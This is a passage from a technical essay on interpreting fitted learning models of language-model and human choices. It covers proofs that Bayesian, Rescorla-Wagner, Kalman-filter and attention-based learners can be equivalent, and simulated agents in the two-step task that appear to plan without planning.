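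These criticisms do not apply to the Rescorla-Wagner model, which has two parameters, specifies a mechanism, and rules out a great deal. In this model, for example, a win can never make the machine that was just played less attractive. But a model can specify a mechanism clearly and still be wrong about the system whose behavior it fits.

Orr and colleagues also pointed out that Centaur and the human participants did different tasks. In one experiment, people had to press a button when they saw one color and hold back when they saw another. Centaur read a written record of such trials, including response times in milliseconds, and predicted the next entry, so any response time it gives is also predicted text.

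The group took this further in *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026). They imagined a demon, named after Pylyshyn, that can write a complete description of any task, including the procedure the player uses. When the demon looks at Centaur playing a four-armed bandit, it sees a network that takes in a sequence of tokens and produces the next one. It sees the same thing in every other experiment, so it judges the two experiments in each of the 12,720 possible pairs to be identical. On this account, Centaur is predicting how a story about someone in an experiment continues.

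A language model in a slot-machine study might be doing the same. But the demon's verdict depends on how coarse its description is. Described at a similar level, every program on a laptop follows the same procedure of fetching an instruction and carrying it out. A network that always predicts the next token could still use different internal procedures for different prompts, and the thought experiment can't show whether it does.

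Richardson and colleagues argued that Pylyshyn's standard is too strict for comparing brains with computers. They renamed it "hard equivalence" and defined a new, intermediate grade of strong equivalence. Two systems meet it to the extent that their processes share seven features, including trial and revision, engagement with uncertainty and responsiveness to the material they work on. They rated Centaur as at most weakly equivalent to human cognition, partly because it often still fit people's choices after researchers removed the task instructions or made them misleading.

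The intermediate standard may suit comparisons of how people and machines tackle long problems, but it is too coarse for learning rates. A player with a constant learning rate and a Bayesian player could score the same on all seven features. Pylyshyn's full standard, though, is stricter than most claims about learning rates need, because a fitted equation does not specify an architecture. Researchers can ask whether a network uses the equation's variables without asking whether it shares basic operations with any other system.

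Linguists had a similar argument in the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) answered critics of their earlier article, which defended studying language models to learn about human language. Two of the commentaries, one by Resnik and one by Nair and Phillips, drew on Marr to argue that matching human behavior at the computational level does not justify conclusions about algorithms or their implementation. Resnik imagined aliens who learn to produce language by reading everything people have written, and asked why their brains should work like ours. Sharks and dolphins both catch prey, but sharks find it by sensing electric fields and dolphins by using echoes.

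Futrell and Mahowald replied that dolphin scientists would learn a lot from sharks whose brains they could examine, including whether the two animals' mechanisms match at some more abstract level. They also expect some convergence, since different network architectures can arrive at similar representations. Their first reply is a good argument for studying the internals of language models, but in making it they concede that similar behavior can come from different mechanisms. Their second is stronger for language than for slot machines, because a hard problem may have few workable solutions, while a game with two machines has many, including counting losses.

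Futrell and Mahowald also draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of real patterns. A person can believe that the moon is not made of cheese without ever having thought about it, so nothing in the head may consistently correspond to the belief, but attributing it still helps predict what the person will do. Futrell and Mahowald think that many concepts in linguistics are real in this sense. A learning rate could also be real in this sense if it predicted choices across many games, even if nothing in the network corresponded to it. To find out how a network does something, Futrell and Mahowald turn to interventions, but they warn that an overly flexible method of analysis can find structure that isn't there.

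Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) turned such concerns into a procedure in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*. In their view, a match between one network and human behavior shows at most that such a match is possible. To explain behavior, researchers need to compare networks that differ in known ways, using conditions where rival theories' predictions differ. A model can fit well overall and still fail in those conditions. The same advice applies when researchers fit a learning rule to a language model's behavior.

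### Three claims and what would refute them

The claim that a fitted model summarizes the observed choices is descriptive. The claim fails if the model behaves unlike the original player when it plays the game on its own, as the best-fitting model of DeepSeek did in Sohail and colleagues' game. If another model predicts the same choices better without extra parameters, it is a better summary.

A functional claim is that the model also predicts choices in new conditions. To test it, researchers have to name those conditions and fix the parameters in advance, because refitting afterward can hide a failure. If they had claimed that a learning rate of 0.2 would hold in the long game, a switch after 11 losses instead of the predicted two would count heavily against the claim, and the same result across repeated runs would refute it.

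A mechanistic claim is that the system holds the fitted model's variables and uses them as the equations describe. For the Rescorla-Wagner model, this claim is false if the network's internal value for a machine moves by a shrinking fraction of each prediction error rather than a fixed one, or if changing that value has no effect on the choices. Failing to find the value with a linear probe is weaker evidence against it, because the network might encode the value in a form the probe can't read. Choices alone can refute a mechanistic claim if no parameter setting could produce them, but they can't establish one.

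## Proofs that different algorithms produce the same choices

For the learning rules that researchers fit most often, a few lines of algebra can prove that procedures that look quite different always produce the same choices.

### A Bayesian learner with a falling learning rate

The Bayesian learner in Godara's study starts with a uniform belief, in which every win rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After k wins in t plays, the mean of its belief is therefore (k + 1) / (t + 2).

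Call this mean m(t), and let r(t) be the outcome of play t, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Before play t the learner had seen t − 1 outcomes, so its wins plus one came to (t + 1) × m(t − 1). The new outcome adds r(t) to the top of the fraction and 1 to the bottom:

m(t) = ((t + 1) × m(t − 1) + r(t)) / (t + 2)

Writing t + 1 as (t + 2) − 1 and rearranging gives:

m(t) = m(t − 1) + (1 / (t + 2)) × (r(t) − m(t − 1))

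This is the Rescorla-Wagner rule with a learning rate of 1/(t + 2), which falls from 1/3 for the first outcome to 1/12 for the tenth. The two learners' estimates match after every possible history, even though one counts wins and plays and never computes a prediction error, while the other counts only plays and adjusts a value by prediction errors.

Each learner could also calculate what the other stores, since multiplying the mean by t + 2 and subtracting 1 gives the number of wins. Even a choice rule that depends on the learner's uncertainty, such as a preference for machines it has rarely tried, would not lead them to choose differently.

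In *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling*, Ostwald and colleagues prove the same result but write the learning rate as 1/(t + 1). The two formulas differ only in what t counts. Here, t is the number of the trial about to start, so the player has seen t − 1 outcomes. At the start of trial 2, the player has seen one outcome, and both formulas give 1/3. Their game also has a single unknown, because if one button wins with probability s, the other wins with probability 1 − s. Every outcome is therefore evidence about both buttons, so a single count of trials is enough, whereas two independent machines would each need their own count.

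Ostwald and colleagues fitted the Bayesian learner and a constant-rate learner to 60 people, who made 300 choices each. The Bayesian learner was the better model for 44 of them and the constant-rate learner for the other 16. They did not fit the falling-rate learner, because it makes the same choices as the Bayesian one. So the 44 people may instead have been using prediction errors to adjust a value. The proof also weakens the common objection that Bayesian theories require too much computation, because in this game a simple update and a trial counter are enough to produce the Bayesian learner's choices.

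Different settings of the study's constant-rate learner can also be exactly equivalent. The learner picks the button with the higher value, apart from random slips. If its learning rate is above 0.5, the latest outcome outweighs everything before it, so a win always puts the chosen button's value above 0.5 and a loss always puts it below. Every such learner stays after a win and switches after a loss, which a player could do without tracking values. The fitted learning rates went up to 0.67, and this model predicts the same choices at 0.67 as at 0.9.

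### A stored value or a sum over the record

The constant-rate rule can be written as V(t) = (1 − α) × V(t − 1) + α × r(t). Replacing V(t − 1) with the same expression one trial earlier gives:

V(t) = (1 − α)² × V(t − 2) + α(1 − α) × r(t − 1) + α × r(t)

Repeating the step back to the start of the game gives:

V(t) = (1 − α)^t × V(0) + α × [r(t) + (1 − α) × r(t − 1) + (1 − α)² × r(t − 2) + … + (1 − α)^(t − 1) × r(1)]

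This is the weighted sum described earlier, in which each reward's weight is (1 − α) times the weight of the one after it. Suppose the learning rate is 0.2, the starting value is 0.5 and the outcomes are a win, two losses and a win. Applying one update at a time takes the value from 0.5 to 0.6, 0.48, 0.384 and 0.5072. In the weighted sum, the starting value contributes 0.2048, the first win 0.1024 and the second win 0.2, which also add up to 0.5072.

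A transformer with the history in its prompt could recompute this sum at each choice, because its attention heads take weighted averages. At each position in the text, a head scores that position and every earlier one, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and uses those weights to average the information at those positions. ALiBi, introduced in *Train Short, Test Long* (2021), subtracts from each score a penalty proportional to distance. The weights then fall exponentially with distance because the softmax exponentiates the scores, as *Linear Recency Bias During Training Improves Transformers' Fit to Reading Times* (2024) explains.

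To match a learning rate of 0.2, the penalty must be −ln(0.8), or about 0.22, per trial. Softmax weights always add up to one, so the text must also include the starting value. If a token just before the first outcome holds the starting value and gets a score bonus of ln(1/0.2), or about 1.61, the head's weights exactly equal the Rescorla-Wagner weights. Like the second Rescorla-Wagner program described earlier, the head stores no value between trials and computes no prediction error.

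This construction is simplest for the version that Zhu and colleagues fit, in which the values of unplayed machines also decay. In the standard version, an earlier layer would first have to count how often the player had returned to each machine. A language model without ALiBi would also have to learn the decay during training.

Some networks can run either of two procedures with the same weights. In *Retentive Network*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2023) designed a language model that, during training, processes a whole text at once by computing sums that give earlier tokens less weight. When it generates text, it instead keeps a running state, which it multiplies by a fixed factor at each token before adding the new information, and the results are equivalent. *State Propagation Also Satisfies* (2026) describes another network with two such forms, which agree "to numerical precision". An observer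 could distinguish the two forms of Sun and colleagues' network by timing them, since the running state takes the same amount of work per token however long the text is, but not by comparing their outputs.

The network's built-in decay could also look like a learning rate. In the default design, the fastest-fading part multiplies its state by 31/32 at each token. The designers fixed that factor before training, and it has nothing to do with reward. If a trial took seven tokens to write down and nothing else affected the weights, an outcome's influence would fall by about 20% per trial, just as it does with a learning rate of 0.2. With 14 tokens per trial, it would fall by about 36%.

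### A Kalman filter that settles to a constant rate

A Kalman filter is the best way to track a quantity that drifts randomly and is observed with noise, if the drift and the noise are both normally distributed. *A simple model for learning in volatile environments* describes a version in which a machine's true average reward takes a small random step on each trial, and the player sees that average plus noise.

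The filter keeps an estimate m and a variance w, which measures how uncertain the estimate is. Let the variance of the noise be 1 and the variance of the drift be q. On each trial the filter does the following:

1. It adds the drift to its uncertainty: P = w + q.
2. It computes a number called the Kalman gain: K = P / (P + 1).
3. It moves the estimate: new m = m + K × (r − m).
4. It reduces its uncertainty: new w = (1 − K) × P.

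*A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning* points out that the third step is the Rescorla-Wagner rule with the gain in place of the learning rate. The gain depends on the uncertainty but not on the rewards, so if the player sees an outcome from the machine on every trial, the gain for each trial is fixed in advance.

Since (1 − K) × P equals P / (P + 1), the new uncertainty is K, and the next gain is (K + q) / (K + q + 1). The gain stops changing when the next gain equals K, which happens when q = K² / (1 − K). A settled gain of 0.2 corresponds to a drift variance of 0.05, a twentieth of the noise variance.

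If P is 0.5 at the first outcome, the learning rates run as follows:

| Outcome | No drift | Drift of 0.05 | Constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.200 |
| 2nd | 0.250 | 0.277 | 0.200 |
| 3rd | 0.200 | 0.246 | 0.200 |
| 5th | 0.143 | 0.218 | 0.200 |
| 10th | 0.083 | 0.202 | 0.200 |
| 20th | 0.045 | 0.200 | 0.200 |

Without drift, the filter's gains equal the Bayesian learner's learning rates. *On-Line Learning of Linear Dynamical Systems* (2018) shows more generally that a filter without drift estimates a mean and does not exponentially forget old data. With drift, old outcomes become less relevant, and the filter settles to a constant learning rate. *Uncertainty–guided learning with scaled prediction errors in the basal ganglia* describes the settled filter as equivalent to a Rescorla-Wagner model whose learning rate is optimal for that amount of drift and noise.

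Economists knew a version of this result by 1960. QuantEcon's *Reverse Engineering a la Muth* recounts how John Muth looked for a forecasting problem that Milton Friedman's "adaptive expectations", a constant-rate rule, would solve optimally, and found that predicting a random walk observed with noise was one. *Causal adaptive intensity estimation for non-stationary point processes* (2026) includes a proof that the optimal filter, once its learning rate settles, is algebraically equivalent to an exponentially weighted average. So a constant learning rate of 0.2 could come from optimal tracking, a simple error-correcting rule, or an attention head that gives more weight to recent text.

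The filter can take a long time to settle. *Exponentially weighted estimands and the exponential family* (2025) finds that it settles most slowly when the drift is small. If the gain starts at 1/3 and eventually settles at 0.01, it is still about 30% above that final value after 100 outcomes.

In a game with two machines, the filter's gain may not stay settled either. While a machine goes unplayed, its average keeps drifting and the filter's uncertainty about it grows. With a drift of 0.05, the filter would use a gain of 0.43 for the first outcome after ten trials away from a machine, while a Rescorla-Wagner learner would still use 0.2.

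### Exact and near equivalence

Two models are exactly equivalent if they give every choice the same probability after every possible history. If they use the same choice rule, the Bayesian learner and the falling-rate learner are exactly equivalent, and so are the two ways of computing the constant-rate value. A Kalman filter with the same choice rule is also exactly equivalent to the constant-rate learner if it starts with its settled uncertainty and sees an outcome from every machine on every trial. Observing more choices does not change the odds between equivalent models.

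Other models are only nearly equivalent. Their probabilities are close but differ after some histories, so more data can separate them. For example, a Kalman filter that starts out less certain is nearly equivalent to a constant-rate learner. Unequal learning rates can also closely mimic a habit of repeating choices, and the Rescorla-Wagner model in *Centaur* (2024) has terms for both.

How much more depends on the gap. Suppose one model gives option A a probability of 0.75, another gives it 0.70, and the first is true. Each time the player picks A, the odds in favor of the first model rise by a factor of 0.75/0.70, or 1.07. Each time the player picks B, they fall by a factor of 0.25/0.30, or 0.83. In natural logarithms, the average gain per choice is:

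0.75 × ln(0.75 / 0.70) + 0.25 × ln(0.25 / 0.30) ≈ 0.0062

Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to ln(20), or about 3.0 nats, so reaching them from even odds takes about 490 choices on average.

Individual experiments vary a lot around that average. After 490 choices, the evidence still has roughly a one in ten chance of favoring the wrong model, and a 95% chance of reaching 20 to 1 takes about 1,700 choices. If the gap is halved, so that the second model predicts 0.725, both of these numbers of choices roughly quadruple. Researchers also usually fit each model's parameters to the data, which tends to narrow the gap further.

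Researchers can collect this many choices from language models. Wang and colleagues recorded 20,000 in each condition of their study of GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5. Even 300 choices per player can be enough to distinguish some pairs of behavioral models. When Ostwald and colleagues simulated groups of 60 Bayesian players, the Bayesian learner reliably scored better than the constant-rate one in their comparison as long as the players slipped on fewer than 40% of choices.

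But the extra data has to include histories on which the models disagree. The Kalman filter in the table differs from the constant-rate learner mainly over the first few outcomes. After one win, with the other machine at 0.5 and an inverse temperature of 5, the filter chooses the same machine again with probability 0.70 and the constant-rate learner with probability 0.62. If the player keeps choosing one machine, the two models are almost identical by the twentieth outcome. Playing 50 short games would therefore distinguish the models much better than extending one game to 1,000 trials. The Kalman model in *Uncertainty-driven regulation of learning and exploration in adolescents* has one parameter for the initial learning rate and another for the final one, and only early outcomes provide much information about the first.

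Researchers who can read a language model's choice probabilities directly can tell 0.75 from 0.70 with one reading after one well-chosen history, instead of hundreds of choices. This removes the sampling noise, but it doesn't help distinguish algorithms that are exactly equivalent, because they produce the same probabilities.

### Which procedure a transformer is likely to use

If two procedures are exactly equivalent, observing more choices never changes the odds between them. The proofs don't establish what those odds are, and the procedures in the class may not be equally likely in a transformer, because its architecture and training could strongly favor one of them.

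Proofs that a transformer can implement a procedure also don't show which algorithm a trained model runs. Goel and Bartlett (2023), in *Can a Transformer Represent a Kalman Filter?*, constructed a one-layer transformer whose estimates stay within any chosen distance of those of a Kalman filter with a constant gain. It computes the estimate that the filter's update would give at each of several recent time steps, then averages these estimates, with the most weight on those closest in value to the latest one. Sharper weighting brings the average closer to the filter's own estimate. Unlike the attention head described above, this transformer needs its own earlier estimates as input, so it relies on stored values. *Transformers as Implicit State Estimators* (2024) describes a different construction that carries out the filter's exact operations. Goel and Bartlett distinguish what a transformer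 can represent from what it learns in training, and they address only the first.

*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) provides some evidence about what transformers learn in a similar problem. Li, Guo and Andreas trained GPT-2 and Pythia models, both small by current standards, to track the order of three or five objects through up to 100 rearrangements. They predicted what four candidate algorithms would look like inside the network and compared these predictions with the activations.

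They found no sign of the most obvious algorithm, which applies the rearrangements one at a time. Some networks appeared to combine neighboring rearrangements into pairs, then pairs into fours, and so on, which takes about seven layers for 100 rearrangements. The others first worked out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, then found the rest of the answer in a similar way. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two algorithms. Pythia models tended to learn the first if they had already been trained on text and the second if they had not. Sometimes the order of the training data alone determined which one a model learned. The four candidate algorithms were clearly not equally likely. However, although a network running an algorithm must show that algorithm's signature, a network can show the signature without running the algorithm. Tracking objects is also a different task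 from learning from reward.

The Rescorla-Wagner rule allows the same shortcut. With a learning rate of 0.2, two updates in a row multiply the old value by 0.64 and add 0.16 times the first reward and 0.2 times the second. A network could merge updates in pairs, then merge the pairs, and get the same value as a learner that applies the updates in order. This third procedure therefore produces the same choices as the other two.

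The number of layers also counts against step-by-step updating. Each update needs the result of the one before, so a 32-layer network that makes one update per layer can handle only 32 trials. It could not process a 100-trial record that way unless it wrote intermediate values out as text. Prediction errors could still appear inside the network. Once one layer has computed the weighted sum at every point in the record, the next could subtract each sum from the reward that followed. Those differences would be prediction errors, but the network would not have used them to learn the values.

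## Simulated agents that look like planners without planning

Proofs settle cases in which two procedures match exactly. When the match is only rough, researchers can write a program, run it on the task, and analyze its choices as they would a person's. Because they know what the program does, they can tell when the analysis is wrong.

Akam and colleagues did this for the two-step task, running each program, or agent, for ten sessions of 10,000 trials. Their model-free agent and their planner work like the two learners described earlier.

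In the original task, the model-free agent earned a reward on 55.8% of trials and the planner on 55.7%, even with each agent's settings tuned to maximize reward. Neither did significantly better than an agent that made its first choice at random and learned only which option to pick inside each room.

People who are told how the task works will plan even when planning brings little extra reward, but animals tend to give up on such strategies. Akam and colleagues therefore studied a simpler version in which planning helps more. Common transitions happen on 80% of trials instead of 70%, and each room has a single option. One room gives a reward on 80% of visits and the other on 20%, and these probabilities swap every 50 trials. The planner now earned a reward on 64.9% of trials and the model-free agent on 59.4%. But with these changes, the standard test for planning no longer worked.

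### A false sign of planning

In the reduced task, the standard regression showed a strong interaction between reward and transition in the model-free agent's choices. This interaction is supposed to indicate planning, but the agent's learning rule doesn't use the transition, so something other than planning must have produced it.

The planner-like pattern came from the values the agent already held when the trial began. Suppose the blue room is currently the good one, which makes left the correct choice, and the agent values left at 0.6 and right at 0.4. With an inverse temperature of 5, it goes left 73% of the time. With a learning rate of 0.2, a win after going left raises the value of left to 0.68, and the agent repeats the choice with probability 0.80. A win after going right raises the value of right to only 0.52, still below left, and the agent repeats the choice with probability 0.40.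 Neither repeat probability depends on which room the agent reached.

What differs is how often each kind of trial follows each choice. A common transition and a win follow 64% of left choices but only 16% of right choices. A rare transition and a win follow 4% of left choices and 16% of right choices. Averaging over the two choices gives:

| Last trial | Share that went left | Repeats after left | Repeats after right | Repeats overall |
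|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | 92% | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| Rare transition, reward | 40% | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Common transition, no reward | 40% | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Rare transition, no reward | 92% | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.56 |

In the last column, a rare transition makes repetition less likely after a reward and more likely after no reward, as it would for a planner. In the two columns before it, the transition has no effect.

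An earlier study had proposed a remedy, which is to add a predictor for whether the last choice was correct. In effect, the regression then compares left choices with left choices and right choices with right choices. When Akam and colleagues did this, the model-free agent's interaction disappeared (P = 0.67), while the planner's shrank by about a third but remained strong. The corrected regression also found no positive interaction in any of the model-free agents that give a first choice some credit for the value of the room it led to.

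The correction has to suit the task. When the payoffs drifted gradually instead of swapping, a yes-or-no predictor left some of the false effect. Akam and colleagues removed the rest by using the size of the difference between the two rooms' payoffs as the predictor. The new predictor is correlated with the interaction, so estimating either reliably may require more data.

The false effect was tiny in the original task because its transitions and payoffs are so random, and Akam and colleagues did not think it cast doubt on published results with people. Dezfouli and Balleine (2013) had already warned in *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits* that the effect could arise if one first choice starts out much better than the other and payoffs change slowly.

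### Two agents that pass the corrected test

Akam and colleagues then built two agents that the corrected regression also classifies as planners.

The reward-as-cue agent treats the last trial as one of four signals for what to do next: a win in blue, a loss in blue, a win in green or a loss in green. It uses ordinary model-free learning to find out how often left and right lead to a reward after each signal. It ends up with a fixed rule of going left after a win in blue or a loss in green, and right after a win in green or a loss in blue. The rule still works when the rooms swap, so the agent has nothing to relearn. In the reduced task, an agent that followed the rule strictly would make the correct choice on about 79% of trials and earn a reward on about 60%, slightly more than the ordinary model-free agent.

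The latent-state agent assumes that one room is good and the other bad, and estimates the probability that the good one is blue. In the reduced task, a win in blue or a loss in green multiplies the odds that blue is good by four (0.8 divided by 0.2), while a win in green or a loss in blue divides them by four. The agent then allows for a small chance that the rooms have just swapped. It usually goes left if blue is more likely to be the good room, and right otherwise. With tuned settings, it earned about as much as the planner.

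Neither agent works out where left and right lead. The reward-as-cue agent goes left after a win in blue because doing so has led to reward before. Akam and colleagues built the link between blue and left into the latent-state agent, in place of what it would learn from long experience.

To compare the three agents, suppose each receives the same record of five trials in which the player always went left. The planner starts with both rooms at 0.5 and has a learning rate of 0.5 and an inverse temperature of 5, as in the simulations. The latent-state agent starts at even odds and assumes a 2% chance of a swap after each trial.

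| Latest trial | Planner: probability of left | Reward-as-cue: next choice | Latent-state: probability that blue is good | Latent-state: usual next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Blue, win | 0.68 | Left | 0.79 | Left |
| 2. Blue, win | 0.75 | Left | 0.92 | Left |
| 3. Green, win | 0.59 | Right | 0.73 | Left |
| 4. Blue, win | 0.64 | Left | 0.90 | Left |
| 5. Blue, loss | 0.30 | Right | 0.68 | Left |

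After the win in green, which followed a rare transition, all three agents shift toward choosing right. A test that uses only the previous trial detects this shift in all three, so it cannot distinguish them.

A regression that includes earlier trials distinguishes the reward-as-cue agent from the planner. On trial 3, the planner still favors left because of the two earlier wins in blue, while the reward-as-cue agent has no record of them. In the simulations, the influence of past trials faded gradually for the planner, but only the latest trial affected the reward-as-cue agent.

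The latent-state agent passes this test too, because the influence of past trials also fades gradually in its choices. The two agents differ on trial 5. The planner values green at 0.75 because of its one win there, and the loss has just lowered its value for blue to 0.47, so it favors right. The latent-state agent treats every win in blue as evidence against green too, and one loss does not outweigh three wins, so it favors left.

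Likelihood-based model comparison can use small differences like this to tell the two apart. Akam and colleagues fitted each type of agent to the choices of every other type, and the true type always fitted best, in both versions of the task. However, they had 100,000 trials from each agent, whereas a person usually plays about 200. The planner and the latent-state agent also fitted each other's choices almost as well as their own, particularly in the original task. Akam and colleagues expected the comparison to be harder with real players, who may mix strategies and won't match any fitted model exactly.

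The planner's model also fitted the latent-state agent's choices better than either model-free model did. A researcher who compared only model-free and model-based learners would therefore conclude that the latent-state agent plans, and more data would make that conclusion look more certain.

The latent-state agent arguably does have a model of its world, since it represents which room is good. Akam and colleagues accept this and describe the difference between model-free and model-based learning as a spectrum, but they still think it matters whether an agent predicts where its actions lead. The agents also count against a claim in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), a critique of how researchers interpret AI performance. According to the paper, performing the two-step task requires incremental learning from feedback, an evaluation of actions that uses the transition structure, and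 memory. A player that strictly follows the reward-as-cue rule needs only memory of one trial to make its first choice in each trial.

### Why planning hardly pays

If planners earned clearly more, researchers could use total reward as a check on the regression. Kool and colleagues looked for the reasons they don't and found five in the design of the original task:

- The range of payoff chances is narrow, so two options differ by only about 17 percentage points on average.
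- The chances drift so slowly that a model-free learner can keep up.
- Rare transitions often send a planner to the room it was trying to avoid.
- Each room offers a choice of its own, which both kinds of learner make in the same way. A player in the worse room can still pick the better option there.
- A single win or loss says little about an option's true chance of paying.

Simulations of all 32 combinations of fixes showed that any one fix alone made little difference, but all five together made the link between planning and reward about 230 times stronger. People who played the redesigned game also planned more than those who played the original.

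In the redesigned game, model-free and mixed players produce similar patterns of repeated choices, so researchers have to fit a full learning model to estimate how much a player plans. Kool and colleagues tested this method on 200 simulated players and found a correlation of 0.68 between the true and estimated amounts of planning. All 200 were mixtures of the two standard learners, so the test did not measure how much planning the method would estimate for a latent-state agent.

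Some recent evaluations of AI models still score the original task by reward. In *S1CogBench*, Hou (2026) tested nine models, mostly small ones built to decide quickly without writing out any reasoning. They earned between 0.49 and 0.55 per trial, and random choice earned 0.50. In the simulations by Akam and colleagues, a well-tuned planner and a well-tuned model-free agent both earned about 0.56, so we can't tell from even the best of these scores which strategy a model used.

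### Planners that look model-free

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and take a planner for a model-free learner. Dezfouli and Balleine argued that this may happen when a planner chooses whole sequences of actions. In their version of the task, players pressed one of the same two keys at each stage. A player might choose "left, then right" as a unit and carry it out regardless of which room the first press led to. If the sequence wins, the player repeats it, even if the transition was rare. The player's first choices then show the effect of reward that researchers attribute to model-free learning, although the player has no stored value for going left.

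Fifteen people each completed 270 trials. If people were running sequences, they should sometimes repeat their second key press even in a different room, where the earlier win is irrelevant. They did so mainly when the last trial was rewarded and they had repeated their first key press, and they were faster on these repeats. A family of models with sequences fitted the choices better than a family that mixed model-free and model-based learning, with a probability of 0.99 that the sequence family was the more common of the two.

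In *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, Morris and Cushman (2019) used simulations to find the limits of this argument. A planner with action sequences looked model-free only if it recorded each outcome as just a win or a loss. If it also recorded which room and option had produced the outcome, it could work out that the other first choice was more likely to lead back to that room, and it no longer looked model-free.

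They then gave 96 people a version with payoffs from −5 to 5 points, which makes a plain record of wins and losses impractical. Reward still directly affected the first choice, and sequences could no longer explain that effect. The signs of sequences also appeared, so people seem to use both processes. The original task could not have shown this, because either process alone can produce the direct effect of reward in that task.

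A planner can also look model-free when its estimates of where its choices lead are uncertain. Akam and colleagues simulated a planner that had to estimate the transition probabilities as it played. When it relied heavily on the latest transition, the direct effect of reward became larger than the interaction. After going left, landing in green and winning, such a planner raises its estimate that left leads to green, so it goes left again. A language model that isn't told the transition probabilities could behave the same way, so a low score for planning would not rule out planning.

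### What the language-model studies could exclude

The studies that reported planning in language models used the original task. Binz and Schulz compared only repetition rates, and Coda-Forno and colleagues ran only the standard regression. Neither group added a predictor for correct choices, looked further back than one trial, or compared the likelihoods of rival agents.

These analyses ruled out an ordinary model-free learner as the explanation for GPT-3's choices, because GPT-3 was less likely to repeat a choice after a rare transition led to treasure. The missing correction probably matters little for the strongest planning scores in the 2024 benchmark, because the false effect is so small in this version of the task. But neither study could rule out the reward-as-cue agent or the latent-state agent.

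Akam and colleagues had two reasons to doubt that people use such strategies in the original task. People play too few trials to discover them, and the experimenters usually explain how the transitions work, which encourages planning. Neither reason is as strong for language models. The sample prompt that Coda-Forno and colleagues published omits how often a spaceship reaches the planet it is named after. The games lasted only 20 rounds, too few to learn a cue rule from rewards, but a language model may not need to learn one during the game. The ships' names already connect each planet to a choice, and returning to where treasure was found is a common enough idea in text.

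These rules are also easy to apply because the whole record is in the prompt. A model needs only the last line to follow the reward-as-cue rule. It can approximate the latent-state agent by comparing the treasure and junk found on each planet, giving more weight to recent trips. Neither rule requires it to estimate where a ship will land.

The same problem affects a result about prompting. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that asking five language models to reason step by step raised their average planning score by 65%, and asking them to consider general principles first raised it by 119%. The models may have planned more, but a model that wrote "the last treasure was on planet X, so go to X" and then went there would also score higher.

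A regression of the recorded choices on earlier trials would show whether only the last trip mattered, without any new games. Separating a planner from a latent-state agent would be harder, because the simulations had 100,000 trials per agent, while the benchmark has about 2,000 rounds per language model by default and the GPT-3 study had 4,000. Akam and colleagues suggested changing the task instead, by sometimes reversing which first choice usually leads to which room, so that a fixed link between a room and a choice stops working.

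## Trained networks whose near-optimal behavior a learning rate fits

The simulated planners and cue-followers ran rules that programmers had written. A neural network can instead learn to play by training on many games, without anyone writing down the rule it follows. Researchers can still calculate what the best possible player would do and compare the network with it.

### Why training favors Bayesian behavior

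In meta-learning, researchers train a network on many versions of a task until it can learn a new version from its inputs alone, with its weights fixed. Suppose each training game has one slot machine, with a win rate drawn at random between 0 and 1, and the network must estimate the probability that the next play wins. Training penalizes the network by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome.

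Among training games that begin with two wins and a loss, the fourth play wins 60% of the time, by the Bayesian learner's formula (2 + 1) / (3 + 2). The network's average penalty is therefore lowest if it answers 0.60. Answering 0.67, the share of wins so far, raises the average penalty by about 0.01 nats per prediction. The same reasoning applies to every other history, so a network that reaches the lowest possible penalty will make the Bayesian learner's predictions, although Bayes' rule appears nowhere in its training. Similarly, training a network to collect rewards pushes it toward Bayes-optimal choices, since these yield the most reward on average across the training games.

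The optimum depends heavily on what those games are like. *Learning Not to Learn* (Lange and Sprekeler, 2020) gave networks a choice between a machine that always paid zero and one whose average payoff varied from game to game around −1. When that average has a standard deviation of 0.5, the risky machine is better in only about 2% of games, so trying it is rarely worthwhile. In theory, a sharp boundary separates conditions where the best player explores from conditions where it always takes the safe machine, and longer games favor exploration. The trained networks largely matched this prediction. Near the boundary, however, 1,000 networks with different random starting points split into a group that never tried the risky machine and a group that explored and learned.

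Predicting the next token may push language models in a similar direction. A text could have come from many sources, and the best guess about its next word weighs all the sources that could have produced the text so far. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) formalizes in-context learning as inference about a hidden task that generated the examples in the prompt. The argument assumes that the examples are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint probability. This is an assumption about the data, not the network. Records of slot-machine games are presumably a tiny part of any training text, and their win rates need not be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Even an ideal text predictor might therefore start with quite different expectations than the Bayesian learner described here.

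### How a constant learning rate fits a falling one

The Bayesian learner's estimates follow the Rescorla-Wagner rule with a learning rate of 1/(t + 2), as shown earlier. This rate averages 0.16 over 10 trials and 0.07 over 40.

A fitted constant rate won't exactly equal the average. One way to approximate it is to find the constant rate that keeps a Rescorla-Wagner learner's values closest to the Bayesian estimates, by mean squared difference. The table does this for a player who starts at 0.5 and sees one outcome per trial from a machine with a random win rate:

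| Trials per game | Average Bayesian rate | Closest constant rate | Typical gap between the estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 40 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The closest rate is higher than the average because a learner with a very low rate takes too long to move away from its starting value.

These gaps are small. With an inverse temperature of 5, a gap of 0.05 in one machine's value changes the probability of a choice by at most about 0.06. In the earlier example, it took about 490 choices to tell a probability of 0.75 from one of 0.70, so a few short games would rarely show that the constant rate was wrong. *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* suggests that Rescorla-Wagner models may have been successful for so long partly because, with a fixed learning rate, they act as crude estimators of the average reward.

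The network is the same in 10-trial and 40-trial games and need not contain a learning rate, but a researcher who fitted a constant rate to each game length would conclude that it learns about half as fast in the longer games. Fitting only the first 10 trials of the longer games would expose the mistake. A Bayesian learner with the same choice rule would again produce a rate of about 0.20, whereas a player that used a slower constant rate in long games would still produce 0.11.

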